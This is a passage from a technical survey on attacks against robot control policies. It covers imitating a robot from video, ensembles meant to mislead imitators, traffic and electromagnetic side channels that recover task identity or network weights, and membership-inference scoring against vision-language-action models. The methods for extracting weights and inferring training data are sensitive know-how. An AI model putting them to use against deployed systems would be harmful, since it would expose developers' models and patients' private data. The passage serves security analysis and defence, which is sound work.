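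The most serious problem for someone copying a policy from video is that a robot's movements can differ from what its policy commanded. Operators often record demonstrations by moving a "leader" arm while a "follower" arm copies it. If the follower is already touching the table and the operator pushes the leader 2 cm lower, the follower presses harder but doesn't move. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced the imitation method Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), uses the leader's positions as actions for this reason. Video of the follower shows it resting on the table, but not the lower position it was commanded to reach.

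*Beyond Implicit Force* (Wong, Liu and Dayoub, 2026) measures the resulting loss in performance by comparing ACT trained on the leader's positions with ACT trained on the positions the follower reached. A perfect film could reveal at most the follower's positions. The paper is not about copying, but its comparison is almost exactly the one a copier needs.

| What ACT learned to predict | Wiping a board | Inserting a plug | Pressing a bottle |
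|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded positions | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Positions reached | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| Positions reached, with motor torque as an extra input | 95% | 50% | 75% |

The wiping result is the most reliable, with 12 successes in 20 trials with the commands and 3 without them. Without the commands, the robot tended to hover over the board instead of pressing on it. For the plug, the difference is only three successes in ten with the commands and none without. Torque readings more than made up for the missing commands, but a film does not contain them either. A sharper camera would probably not help much, since *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) notes that the image changes only subtly when a gripper makes contact.

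In a fourth task, stopping on a block of soft foam, every version stopped at about the right height. Folding towels is probably more like the foam task than the plug task, because it takes a firm pinch but little pressure. Someone filming with a phone is therefore less of a threat to a manufacturer whose robot seats connectors than to one whose robot folds towels.

### From film to training data

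Imitation from observation is imitation learning without recorded actions. The copier has a sequence of images and has to supply the commands.

The copier first estimates the motion, using software that locates the gripper and the towel in every frame and calculates their positions in three dimensions. A single camera measures movement towards or away from the lens much less accurately than sideways movement. The copier also needs to know which way is down, or the surrogate will learn motions tilted by the angle of the phone.

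Next, the copier infers the actions. The method in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) starts with the learner's own robot, which moves about while software records each state *s*, each command *a* and the state that follows. A network *f*, called an inverse dynamics model, learns to work backwards from two successive states to the command between them. In the version that Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, describe, training minimises the sum of

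|*a*ₜ − *f*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)|

over the recorded steps. The copier then applies *f* to the states in the film. If the copier's arm covers only 80% of the commanded distance in each step, a filmed movement of 8 mm becomes a command of 10 mm. Pressing defeats the method. An arm that rests on the table and an arm that pushes down on it both produce two identical states, so *f* has to give them the same command.

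The third job is to fit the motion to another body. For a human hand, software searches for the robot pose whose fingertips and joints come closest to the person's. Fitting is easier when the footage shows a robot, and nearly trivial if the rival can buy the same model of arm. On a different arm, some motions will be too fast or out of reach. Takahashi and colleagues detect these by predicting where the inferred command would take the robot and comparing that with the demonstrated position. For each coordinate, the score is exp(−error/σ), where σ sets the tolerance, so a perfect match scores 1 and an error of σ scores 0.37. In their tests with 15 people, warning the demonstrators about infeasible motions made the resulting policies more than three times as successful. A rival can't slow down the robot it films, so it can only discard the infeasible motions or give them less weight.

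Finally, the copier trains the surrogate by behaviour cloning on the filmed states and inferred actions. The surrogate's cameras will capture different images from the phone's, so the copier needs to adjust the training images. Some methods replace images with three-dimensional points, and others edit the video. Phantom, covered in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), erases the human arm from each frame and draws a robot in its place.

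### Robots that learned from video

*Dexterous Manipulation Policies from RGB Human Videos via 3D Hand-Object Trajectory Reconstruction* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes VideoManip, a system that used one ordinary colour video of a person for each task and no robot demonstrations. VideoManip reconstructed the hand and the objects, transferred the motion to a four-fingered robot hand and generated 1,000 variations with the objects in different places.

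The robot succeeded in 44 of 70 trials, or 62.9%, across seven tasks (counting tea-pouring twice, because it was filmed in two settings). It closed a drawer nine times in ten but screwed in a light bulb four times in ten. The variations accounted for much of this success. When pouring tea, a policy trained on a single trajectory succeeded in 1 of 15 trials, while one trained on 1,000 trajectories succeeded in 13. Without the correction for gravity, a policy trained from the video filmed away from the robot never poured successfully.

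Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos*, came closer to the laundry case because their simulated videos showed other robots. Their method skips the explicit reconstruction and uses one network to compress the change between two frames into eight numbers. A second network must rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers, so the numbers come to describe the movement. The policy then learns from a small set of demonstrations with recorded actions to turn these numbers into commands for its own arm.

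For eight held-out LIBERO tasks, the training data included videos of other arms but no actions from the policy's own arm. The policy succeeded in 48.6% of attempts at these tasks, compared with almost none without the videos. A test on a real arm used videos of human hands performing six new tasks. With 50 videos per task and no robot demonstrations of those tasks, the arm succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 6% without the videos. Adding five robot demonstrations per task raised these figures to 42% and 23%. Most of the remaining failures were missed grips. The videos had taught the arm where to go and roughly what to do there, but they helped much less with positioning the gripper over the last centimetre.

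With a second synchronised camera, the codes explained 83% of the variation in movement along the first camera's line of sight, up from 62%, and the success rate on the real arm rose from 21% to 46%. A visitor filming with one phone would get the weaker results, but could easily use a second.

These experiments show that a robot can learn a skill from video, but none was an attack. The people in Chen, Dong and colleagues' videos performed for a fixed camera placed roughly at their eye level. Hausdörfer and colleagues had 600 robot demonstrations of other tasks to build on. Without any robot data, learning from video can fail completely. In *EC-Flow* (2025), which used simulated doors, 50 human videos alone gave 0% success, two robot demonstrations alone gave 46%, and both together gave 70%. A robotics company that films a competitor's robot already has plenty of robot data, so it is a more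 plausible copier than an amateur.

### A copied skill or a copied policy

None of those experiments compared the learner with a target policy, so they measured only whether the robot could do the task. A rival might teach its robot to fold towels using film of Gobano's robot, but if film of a hotel employee would have worked as well, the rival took very little from Gobano's policy. It may still have saved money, because Gobano's robot showed how to fold towels with pincers.

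Equal success rates would be weaker evidence of copying than shared details that don't affect the result, such as which corner the robot grips first, where it pauses and how it shakes out a crumpled edge. Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence, because nobody would choose to make them.

A match is weaker evidence of copying when the habit is common. Suppose the two robots agree on five such choices, each with two options. If independent developers choose each option half the time, all five match by chance once in 32 cases. If 90% of developers make the same choice as Gobano on each of the five because they trained on the same public videos, an independent robot matches on all five 59% of the time. An investigator therefore needs a comparison group of towel-folding robots whose developers never saw the film. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that separately trained policies can behave very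 differently, which suggests that chance matches may be less common, but they studied small policies without a shared pretrained model.

It would be stronger evidence of copying if the rival's robot changed after the owner's did. If the owner changes an arbitrary habit of its robot in March and the rival's robot adopts it in June, while the comparison group does not, coincidence is a poor explanation. Footage and training records obtained in a lawsuit would be stronger still. An owner can also plant a mark in the robot's behavior, provided that it survives imitation and is visible from a distance.

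### Policies that mislead an imitator

A robot at work has to move, so its owner can't hide the movements from everyone in the room. The ensemble, or group of policies, that Zhan and colleagues propose is meant to mislead imitators instead. The owner picks one policy at random for each episode. The observer doesn't know which policy was in control and clones the mixture:

π_clone(*a* | *s*) = Σᵢ *p*(*i* | *s*) πᵢ(*a* | *s*).

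Here *p*(*i* | *s*) is the share of visits to state *s* that occurred under policy *i*. The owner looks for the ensemble that solves

minimise E[*R*(clone)] subject to E[*R*(ensemble)] ≥ α,

where *R* is the total reward in an episode and α is the worst performance that the owner will accept. In practice, Zhan and colleagues maximise E[*R*(ensemble)] − β E[*R*(clone)], where β sets how much the owner cares about harming the clone.

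Suppose policy A starts each fold at the towel's left corner, 30 cm left of centre, and succeeds 98% of the time. Policy B starts at the right corner, 30 cm right of centre, and succeeds 96% of the time. Used equally often, they average 97%, which satisfies α = 95%. A clone trained on both to minimise squared error reaches for the average of the two positions, the middle of the edge, and never folds a towel. With β = 0.6 and success as the reward, the pair scores 0.97 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.97. A clone of policy A alone would succeed 98% of the time, so policy A alone scores 0.98 − 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.39.

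Zhan and colleagues tested the idea on a 10-by-10 grid with the goal in one corner. An agent starts on a random square, can move in four directions or stay put, and loses a point per step until it reaches the goal or has taken 100 steps. They trained two policies together, then cloned them from a million recorded steps.

| Ensemble | Average steps, ensemble | Average steps, clone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to mislead | 16.2 | 44.3 |
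| Ordinary, equally good | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary, poor | 44.6 | 44.5 |

Only the ensemble trained to mislead performed much better than its clone. But an optimal policy needs about 9 steps, so its agents took 80% longer than necessary. If Gobano's robot also took 80% longer, it would fall from 68% of a human's pace to 38%. The paper's headline figure, a more than fivefold degradation, compares the clone with the optimal policy. The clone was 2.7 times slower than the ensemble, which is what the owner would actually run.

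Even that overstates the protection. In a simple example, squares P and Q are next to each other and to the goal, and each episode starts on one of them at random. Policy A always enters the goal from Q and policy B always enters it from P, so each takes 1.5 steps on average. B passes through P in every episode and A only when it starts there, so two-thirds of the recorded moves from P go to the goal. A clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies averages 1.5 steps, the same as the ensemble, whereas one that chose between A and B with equal probability at every step would average 2.

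The same holds for any such ensemble if the data are unlimited and every episode runs to the end, which explains why the clones of the ordinary ensembles did as well as the originals. The gap in the first row must therefore come from episodes cut off at 100 steps. On some squares beside the goal, the misleading policies stood still until the cutoff, so the records contained many examples of this.

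Cut-offs can at most double the average, to about 32 steps, because each abandoned episode has already taken the ensemble 100 steps and can take the clone at most 100 more. The reported average is 44, probably because Zhan and colleagues calculated the expected time from each square before capping it at 100. If a clone gets stuck for 10,000 steps on 1% of journeys from a square, that calculation gives the square the full 100 steps, as if the clone always failed from there.

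### Sorting the films

The defence also assumes that the observer ignores the robot's earlier movements. Since one policy controls a whole episode, a copier can sort the towel films by which corner the robot grips first, train on one group and lose only half the data. Subtler differences take slightly longer to spot. If policy A makes a movement 80% of the time and policy B makes it 20% of the time, three such movements in a row put the odds at 64 to 1 in favour of A. The owner can't prevent this by switching policies at every step, because the robot would then behave like the clone.

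Zhan and colleagues tested an observer with memory, using a recurrent network to predict from the trajectory so far which policy is in control. In preliminary results, training against this observer produced either optimal or severely impaired policies, and either way the clone performed about as well as the ensemble. They conclude that an observer with a powerful enough model should be able to imitate any policy.

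Ordinary imitation learners now have some of this ability. ACT includes a variable meant to capture the style or intent of each recorded motion, which could separate left-corner folds from right-corner ones without labels. Flow matching has the same advantage, so the squared-error clone in the towel example is weak by 2026 standards.

Zhan and colleagues leave out imitation methods that practise in the environment because practice may be costly. But it costs little for a rival that has a robot, a table and a pile of towels. One such method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward that a policy seems to maximise and trains a new policy to maximise it. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) treats this as a serious privacy risk and proposes deceptive behaviour to prevent it. For towel folding, there is little to infer or hide, because anyone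 can see what a folded towel looks like.

*Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (2021) has the more modest aim of making an imitator need more demonstrations and more training. It randomises the actions of the owner's policy within a limit on lost performance, and tests this on three Atari games. The method could help against someone who has ten minutes of film, but it would probably do less than a ban on phones against someone who has 18 hours of towel footage.

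## What network traffic and hardware give away

A side channel leaks information about a computation through its timing, the size of its messages or physical by-products such as heat and electromagnetic radiation. An attacker may be able to use one without having an account with the provider or ever seeing the robot. Encryption hides the content of a message, but an eavesdropper can usually still see when the robot sent it and how large it was.

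Researchers have used side channels to identify which task a robot was doing and which kind of neural network a computer was running, and to recover some of a network's weights. Of these, only the weights would let a thief run the model. None of the experiments below recovered more than 9,564 weights, and a VLA has billions.

### Recognising tasks from encrypted traffic

Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022), in *Can You Still See Me?*, recorded the encrypted traffic between a laptop and a small robot arm. The arm could move along any combination of three axes, giving seven kinds of movement. Commands with more coordinates are longer, and encryption preserves most of the difference. A small neural network identified the movement from the length and timing of each packet about 60% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It recognised 97% of the movements along all three axes but 31% of those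 along only the second and third.

Whole routines were easier to recognise than single movements. Shah and colleagues tested four warehouse routines, with more than 100 recordings of each. They recognised 97% of pushes and pulls, 88% of packing routines and 84% of pick-and-place routines.

A worse network connection seemed to help the eavesdropper. When Shah and colleagues added a 100 ms delay to their emulated network, the classifier identified every movement correctly, and it did almost as well when the network dropped a tenth of the packets. They suggest that the delays made the timing of the movements more distinct, but a delay that is the same for every packet carries no information about the movement. If they recorded each movement in its own session, the classifier may have learned to recognise the session rather than the movement, and a random split between training and test packets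 would not have revealed this. The near-perfect figures are therefore weak evidence about real networks.

Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, studied a larger arm, the Kinova Gen3, running scripts over a stable wired connection. They assumed the attacker owned an identical arm and had studied its traffic. The arm moved an object, poured water, turned on a switch and pressed a key, 50 times each, with varying speeds, routes and object positions.

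Methods designed to recognise websites from encrypted traffic did poorly on these recordings. The best reached 71.5% accuracy, and two deep-learning methods barely beat the 25% expected from guessing, probably because 200 recordings were too few to train them. Tang and colleagues then searched each recording for traffic patterns typical of individual commands, such as closing the gripper, and classified the action by the number, length and spacing of those commands. This method was right 97% of the time.

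The classifier had to choose one of the four actions, so it would have given one of those labels even to a robot doing something else, such as wiping a table. A correct label gives at most two bits of information, which may be enough to reveal when a patient takes medicine each day but is far too little to copy a policy.

Neither experiment involved a VLA. When a robot's policy runs on a provider's server, the robot sends camera images over the internet and receives action chunks, usually at a regular rate. The chunks can all have the same length, whatever the robot is doing. The image traffic is more likely to reveal something, because compressed video needs more data when more of the scene changes. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that identified encrypted video streams from their changing data rates.

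### The cost of hiding traffic

A provider can pad packets to standard sizes. The Kinova's gripper commands take just over 100 bytes, so padding them to 800 makes them about eight times as large. Tang and colleagues' classifier was still right about 70% of the time with this padding, because padding doesn't hide timing.

They also tried sending packets at fixed intervals, with dummy packets when the robot had nothing to send. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 30%, but one such setting increased traffic 478-fold. The classifier's small remaining advantage over guessing may have come from the duration of each action, which the defence did not hide.

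Shah and colleagues tested Tor, a network that relays messages through several computers in equal-sized cells. Tor reduced recognition of the warehouse routines to between 45% and 51%, but it made delays irregular, which is a problem for a robot that needs its next command on time.

Constant-rate traffic would probably add less overhead for a rented VLA than for the Kinova, because the VLA's camera stream is already almost continuous. The provider could fix the video's data rate, which would reduce picture quality when the scene is busy.

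Running the policy on the robot removes this traffic. *ActQuant* (2026), a paper on a method for compressing VLAs, describes this as a privacy benefit because raw camera data no longer goes to a remote server. But the developer then has to put the weights on a machine that someone else controls.

### Identifying the architecture

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues tried to identify a network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) from the electromagnetic radiation of a Jetson Nano. Jetson is Nvidia's family of small computers for robots and other devices. Developers already run VLAs on some Jetson boards, as *vla.cpp* (2026) describes.

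The board ran 15 well-known image-recognition networks with 2.5 million to 43.3 million weights. A probe above the chip recorded a recognisable pattern for each network, and each took a characteristic time to run. A classifier trained on thousands of these measurements identified the network from a single new measurement with 99% accuracy, even when the training measurements had not included that network's weights.

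The conditions favored the attacker. The graphics processor ran at 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its maximum speed, and the board sent a signal just before each run. Horváth and colleagues also trained and tested the classifier on the same board. Most importantly, the classifier could only select from networks it had been trained on.

That last condition may be easy to meet for a robot model, because companies commonly fine-tune open models and there are a limited number of strong ones. A thief who identifies which one a company used only has to recover the changes from fine-tuning.

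### Recovering weights from a chip

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products in steps. The radiation from each step depends slightly on how many bits change inside the chip. An attacker who knows the inputs can calculate how the radiation should have varied over many runs for every possible value of a weight (65,536 values for a 16-bit weight). The correct value should fit the measurements best.

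Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*, 2023) used this method against an image-recognition network with millions of weights. They assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture and could open the device and place a probe near the chip. On a Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters, which were all the parameters in the first two layers. This required up to 20 million measurements, which took ten days to collect and one or two days to align, plus about six minutes of calculation per weight. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters.

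In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made the method more efficient by modelling groups of calculations the processor carries out together. They also attacked the specialised circuits that large models use for most of their arithmetic. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network.

*Kraken* also reports measurements taken from a metre away, through glass. An antenna recorded the radiation from a desktop graphics card while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with a billion weights. Horvath and colleagues assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and had to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. In three tests, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They describe the leak as real but not yet practical to exploit.

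| Attack | Model | What it recovered | Measurements | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture study | 15 known networks, up to 43.3 million weights | Which network was running | One, after training | Probe above the chip |
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | Image network, millions of weights | 9,564 parameters | Up to 20 million | Opened device and probe |
| BarraCUDA, Orin Nano | The same design | 316 parameters | Up to 3 million | The same, with control of the inputs |
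| Kraken, close range | Two-layer network | 288 weights | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | Probe, with control of the inputs |
| Kraken, one metre | Llama 3.2 1B | A ranking of candidates for one weight at a time | 2 million | Antenna, seven weights already known |

### From thousands of weights to billions

Collecting the measurements would not be the main obstacle for someone who has a robot. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) quotes Nvidia's figure of 10.9 runs a second for GR00T N1.6, an earlier GR00T model, on one of the company's robot computers. At that rate, 20 million runs would take about 21 days.

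The calculation is much harder. At six minutes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights would take one machine about 80,000 years. The work is easy to split among machines, but 10,000 of them would still need about eight years. Horvath and colleagues judged that they lacked the computing resources to extract even their whole image network, but that a well-funded company or state could have them.

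Fine-tuning could leave a thief far fewer weights to recover. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer keeps the original weights fixed, trains two thin matrices for each large one, and adds their product to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, two matrices of width 16 contain 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. *Kraken* points out that a thief who has the open model needs only these. If the same share applied to a whole model with 7 billion weights, the thief would have about 55 million to recover. At six minutes per weight, 1,000 machines would finish in under eight months.

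But six minutes is probably far too low for a VLA. To simplify the search, the attacks on 8-bit weights set some of a layer's inputs to zero. Horvath and colleagues say this does not work on language models, which turn text into fixed vectors before the first layer. They estimate that recovering one weight of Llama could then require searching as many as 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 270 million times as many as for a 16-bit weight alone. VLAs contain language models, so they probably present the same difficulty.

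A thief with physical access to a robot would probably look for the model's files first. These side-channel attacks are worth the effort only if the developer has closed the easier routes, such as unencrypted storage. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) extracted the complete file system of a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot, without having to reconstruct the files value by value from measurements of the chip.

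Developers can make the measurements harder by shielding the hardware, adding electrical noise or randomising the order of multiplications. Metal shielding should prevent measurements from a metre away, but someone who owns the robot can remove it. Changing the order slows the model, which matters when a robot is waiting for its next movement. When Horvath and colleagues reported the BarraCUDA leak to Nvidia, the company acknowledged it and advised users to prevent physical access, which a developer that sells robots to the public cannot do.

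### Weights without their units

Stolen weights may still not reproduce the robot's behaviour. Many policies output each part of an action on a standard scale, and a separate file converts it into a physical movement. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, calls such information action-space metadata and argues that it is part of the policy. A common conversion is

*a* = *q*₁ + *z*(*q*₉₉ − *q*₁),

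where *z* is the model's output, *a* is the physical action, and *q*₁ and *q*₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that kind of movement in the training data. Suppose the model outputs 0.75 for forward movement. If the percentiles are −20 mm and 20 mm, the hand moves forward 10 mm. With percentiles of −10 mm and 50 mm from another dataset, the same output moves it 35 mm.

Tai tested the effect by replaying LIBERO demonstrations in simulation. He kept the standardised actions the same but converted them with metadata from a different group of tasks. Successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 for one group, and from 26 out of 26 to none for another. When he moved the first group's metadata towards the wrong values in steps, successes went from 28 to 17, 7, 0 and 2.

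These were replays of recorded actions, with no policy to detect and correct errors. A working VLA might recover from some of them, so the results do not measure how badly a stolen model would perform.

The metadata gives little protection against theft. A thief needs only two numbers from it for each kind of movement, and the file is likely to be on the same device as the weights. A thief without the file could run the stolen model on images from a few moments when the robot's true commands are known. Two such moments with different outputs give two equations for each kind of movement, enough to solve for both numbers. The thief would also need the right camera processing, control rate and gripper convention, and a robot with a similar body. These requirements would delay use of the model, but a competent robotics company could probably meet them.

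### Keeping the weights in protected memory

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor. Other software on the device, including the operating system, cannot read its memory. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program loaded there. A developer can check this statement and send the decryption key for the weights only if the right program is loaded.

Protected memory on small devices has historically been tiny, around 16 MiB according to *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020). A VLA with 7 billion weights at one byte each would be more than 400 times too large. *DarkneTZ* therefore protected only the last layers of several image classifiers. With a single layer hidden, membership inference did no better than guessing, and the performance overhead was 3%. Filling the protected memory raised the overhead to as much as 10%. But the other layers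 remained readable. A thief who had all but the last layer of a VLA could train a replacement for that layer on the robot's recorded actions, which should be much easier than copying the whole policy through queries.

Passing a large model through the protected memory in pieces would be too slow for most robots. According to *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models*, the part of GR00T N1.6 that generates actions already reads gigabytes of weights for each chunk of actions, and memory speed limits how fast it runs. Decrypting and moving the weights each time would add to the slowest part of the process.

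Newer designs remove the fixed memory limit. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) used Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which can protect an entire virtual machine and give it as much memory as the device has available. With this protection, queries to language models with up to a billion weights took less than 5.15% longer than in ordinary programs on the same board.

Despite that low percentage, the method is not yet suitable for robots. Commercial chips with the feature did not exist when the paper appeared in April 2026, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype that could not run the protected models on a graphics processor. Llama 3.2 1B took almost five minutes to answer a typical chatbot query. A chat answer takes many more steps than an action chunk, but a robot may need its next chunk in a tenth of a second. Arm's planned support for graphics processors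 should make the models much faster, though the percentage overhead of protection could then change.

Trusted execution also does not stop the electromagnetic attacks described above. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks and side channels inside the processor from their threat model. Their system protects a model from a malicious operating system, which is a more common danger than a probe above the chip. A developer worried about both would need protected memory as well as hardware that leaks less.

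### Data that leaves through the vendor

Footage and measurements can also leave a robot through its manufacturer's ordinary services. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded a Unitree G1's communications for ten minutes. Every five minutes, without notifying the operator, the robot sent the manufacturer's servers a report on its battery, orientation, running software and joints, including the torque and temperature of every joint. At 50 commands a second, a robot carries out 15,000 commands between reports, so someone reading them could tell when it was working but could not reproduce its movements.

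It is less clear whether the robot also sent sound or pictures. Mayoral-Vilches's longer account of the same research says it sent both. The shorter one says the limited inspection could not confirm this, although the robot had software that could stream video to the cloud. Each report the team decoded was about 4.6 kilobytes. The team also measured about 1.03 megabits a second on one connection, which would amount to 39 megabytes in five minutes if that rate continued. The decoded reports account for almost none of that, but the difference alone does not show what else the robot sent.

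Household robots provide firmer evidence of a leak. In December 2022 the journalist Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that private images taken by test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached social media. The maker, iRobot, had sent the images to a contractor to be labelled as training data, and workers who handled them had shared them online, so the leak required no attack on the neural network. iRobot said that the testers had agreed to the recording and that the machines were not ordinary consumer models.

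## Telling whether a demonstration was used in training

In membership inference, someone who already has a recording tries to find out whether a developer trained a policy on it. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm. If a hospital fine-tuned a policy only on sessions with stroke patients, anyone who can show that a patient's session was in the fine-tuning data learns that the patient had a stroke.

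In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies on about 200 simulated demonstrations each and could then identify the training demonstrations almost without error. They did not test pretraining data, where the attack would probably do much worse. In *VLALeaks*, Luan, Liu and colleagues also study membership inference against VLAs, and warn that these models put privacy and intellectual property at risk because they memorise training data and robot data is expensive to collect.

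### One step or a whole demonstration

Peng and colleagues define membership for a single time step and for a whole demonstration. A step consists of images, an instruction and an action, and it is a member if the developer trained on it. A demonstration is a member if at least a fraction ρ of its steps are members.

The choice of ρ matters when a developer trims demonstrations. Suppose the developer cuts 60 steps in which the robot stands still from a 400-step demonstration. The remaining 85% make it a member if ρ is 0.8 but not if ρ is 1. A patient might object to the use of even one frame, so a low ρ suits a privacy complaint better. The choice made no difference in the experiments, because each demonstration was used either in full or not at all.

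Whole demonstrations should be easier to classify than single steps, since each step adds some evidence. But neighbouring steps look alike, so 100 steps provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would. Gomrokchi, Amin and Aboutalebi (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of this correlation on policies that learn by trial and error.

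### Five ways to score a recording

Behaviour cloning fits a policy more closely to the actions in its training set than to other actions, and most of the attacks use this difference. The attacker submits a demonstration's recorded images and instruction to the policy and computes a score from the output. Peng and colleagues tested five kinds of score.

| Score | What it measures | What the attacker needs besides the images |
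|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | The probability that the model gives to the recorded action | Instruction, recorded action, token probabilities |
| Confidence | The probability that the model gives to its own most likely tokens | Instruction, token probabilities |
| Action error | The distance between the generated and recorded actions | Instruction, recorded action |
| Smoothness | How little the generated action changes from one step to the next | Instruction |
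| Curvature | How little that change itself varies | Instruction |

The last three need only black-box access. For an action made of *L* tokens *y*₁ to *y*_L, the likelihood score is

(1/*L*) Σⱼ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *o*, *l*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁),

where *o* is the observation and *l* the instruction. The attacker supplies the correct earlier tokens each time, so an early mistake does not affect the later ones. The confidence score has the same form but uses whichever token is most probable.

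Action error is easy to calculate by hand. The table below shows the action from the introduction's invented pill-box step beside the outputs of two imaginary policies, on a scale where 1 means 40 mm.

| Part of the action | Recorded | Policy trained on this step | Policy not trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Sideways | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Up | −0.50 | −0.47 | −0.35 |
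| First rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Third rotation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gripper (1 is closed, 0 is open) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the differences | | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The score is the negative of the sum, so steps used in training score higher. With a threshold of −0.20, the attacker correctly concludes that the first policy trained on the step (−0.06) and the second did not (−0.40). A variant averages the squared differences instead, giving about 0.0002 for the first policy and 0.0060 for the second. If the first policy had opened the gripper one frame early, its error would have been 1.06, and the attacker would have wrongly concluded that it had not trained on the step. Averaging the score over a whole demonstration reduces the effect of such errors.

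Smoothness and curvature are scores based on the idea that a policy generates steadier actions on images it trained on. Smoothness is minus the average size of *â*ₜ − *â*ₜ₋₁, where *â*ₜ is the action generated at step *t*. Curvature is minus the average size of *â*ₜ − 2*â*ₜ₋₁ + *â*ₜ₋₂. If a policy generates forward movements of 4, 8, 12 and 16 mm, each movement is 4 mm larger than the last, so smoothness is −4 and curvature is 0. For movements of 10, 4, 12 and 6 mm, the scores are about −6.7 and −14. Neither score uses the recorded action, so a member with sharp turns can score below a non-member with a simple, smooth path.

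### Results on three policies

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0-FAST and π0.5 on half of each of four LIBERO suites and kept the other half as non-members. Each training half held 190 to 226 demonstrations. The tests compared 10,000 steps from each half, and 100 whole demonstrations from each. OpenVLA and π0-FAST output tokens, but π0.5 uses flow matching and gives no token probabilities, so Peng and colleagues used its flow-matching training error in place of the likelihood. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four suites.

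| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood or training error, one step | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Confidence, one step | 0.84 | 0.68 | not tested |
| Action error, one step | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood or training error, whole demonstration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence, whole demonstration | 1.00 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Action error, whole demonstration | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
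| Smoothness, whole demonstration | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Curvature, whole demonstration | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Hiding the token probabilities gives a provider little protection. On OpenVLA, action error was a better score than likelihood, even though it doesn't need those probabilities. The likelihood score was better for single steps on π0-FAST, however. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 95% of member steps, while action error found 29%.

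Smoothness and curvature worked well only on OpenVLA, while action error worked on all three models. One possible reason is that OpenVLA sometimes issues faulty gripper commands, which Shi and colleagues counted when they distilled the model. Each faulty command adds a large jump to the generated sequence, so if OpenVLA makes more of these errors on unfamiliar images, its sequences for those images would be less smooth. The smoothness result is therefore weak evidence about other VLAs.

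On π0-FAST, the attack based on action error missed a few whole demonstrations. In each suite, 96 to 99 of the 100 members scored above every non-member, but the rest scored below nearly all the non-members. A step with a huge error may have dominated their averages. If so, an attacker who used the median would have caught them too.

The perfect scores for whole demonstrations are less precise than they look, because the test used only 100 non-members. The lowest false positive rate above zero it could measure was 1%, so the results that Peng and colleagues report at a 0.1% false positive rate were measured with no false alarms in 100. The actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3% and still produce that outcome.

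### Why fine-tuned policies leak so much

Peng and colleagues tracked OpenVLA during fine-tuning on one suite, LIBERO-Spatial. Action error gave an AUC of 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 updates, 0.91 after 3,000, and 0.92 to 0.93 from 5,000 onwards. Task success was 60% after 1,000 updates and about 70% later. Stopping after 1,000 updates would therefore have lowered task success by about ten percentage points and still left most of the leak. Gomrokchi and colleagues had also found that leakage in reinforcement learning depended strongly on how far training had progressed.

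The number of updates alone doesn't show how often the model saw each recording. Each update used 128 time steps. If the 216 training demonstrations had about 125 steps each, or 27,000 in all, the model had made fewer than five passes over them after 1,000 updates and about 120 by the end, after 25,000 updates.

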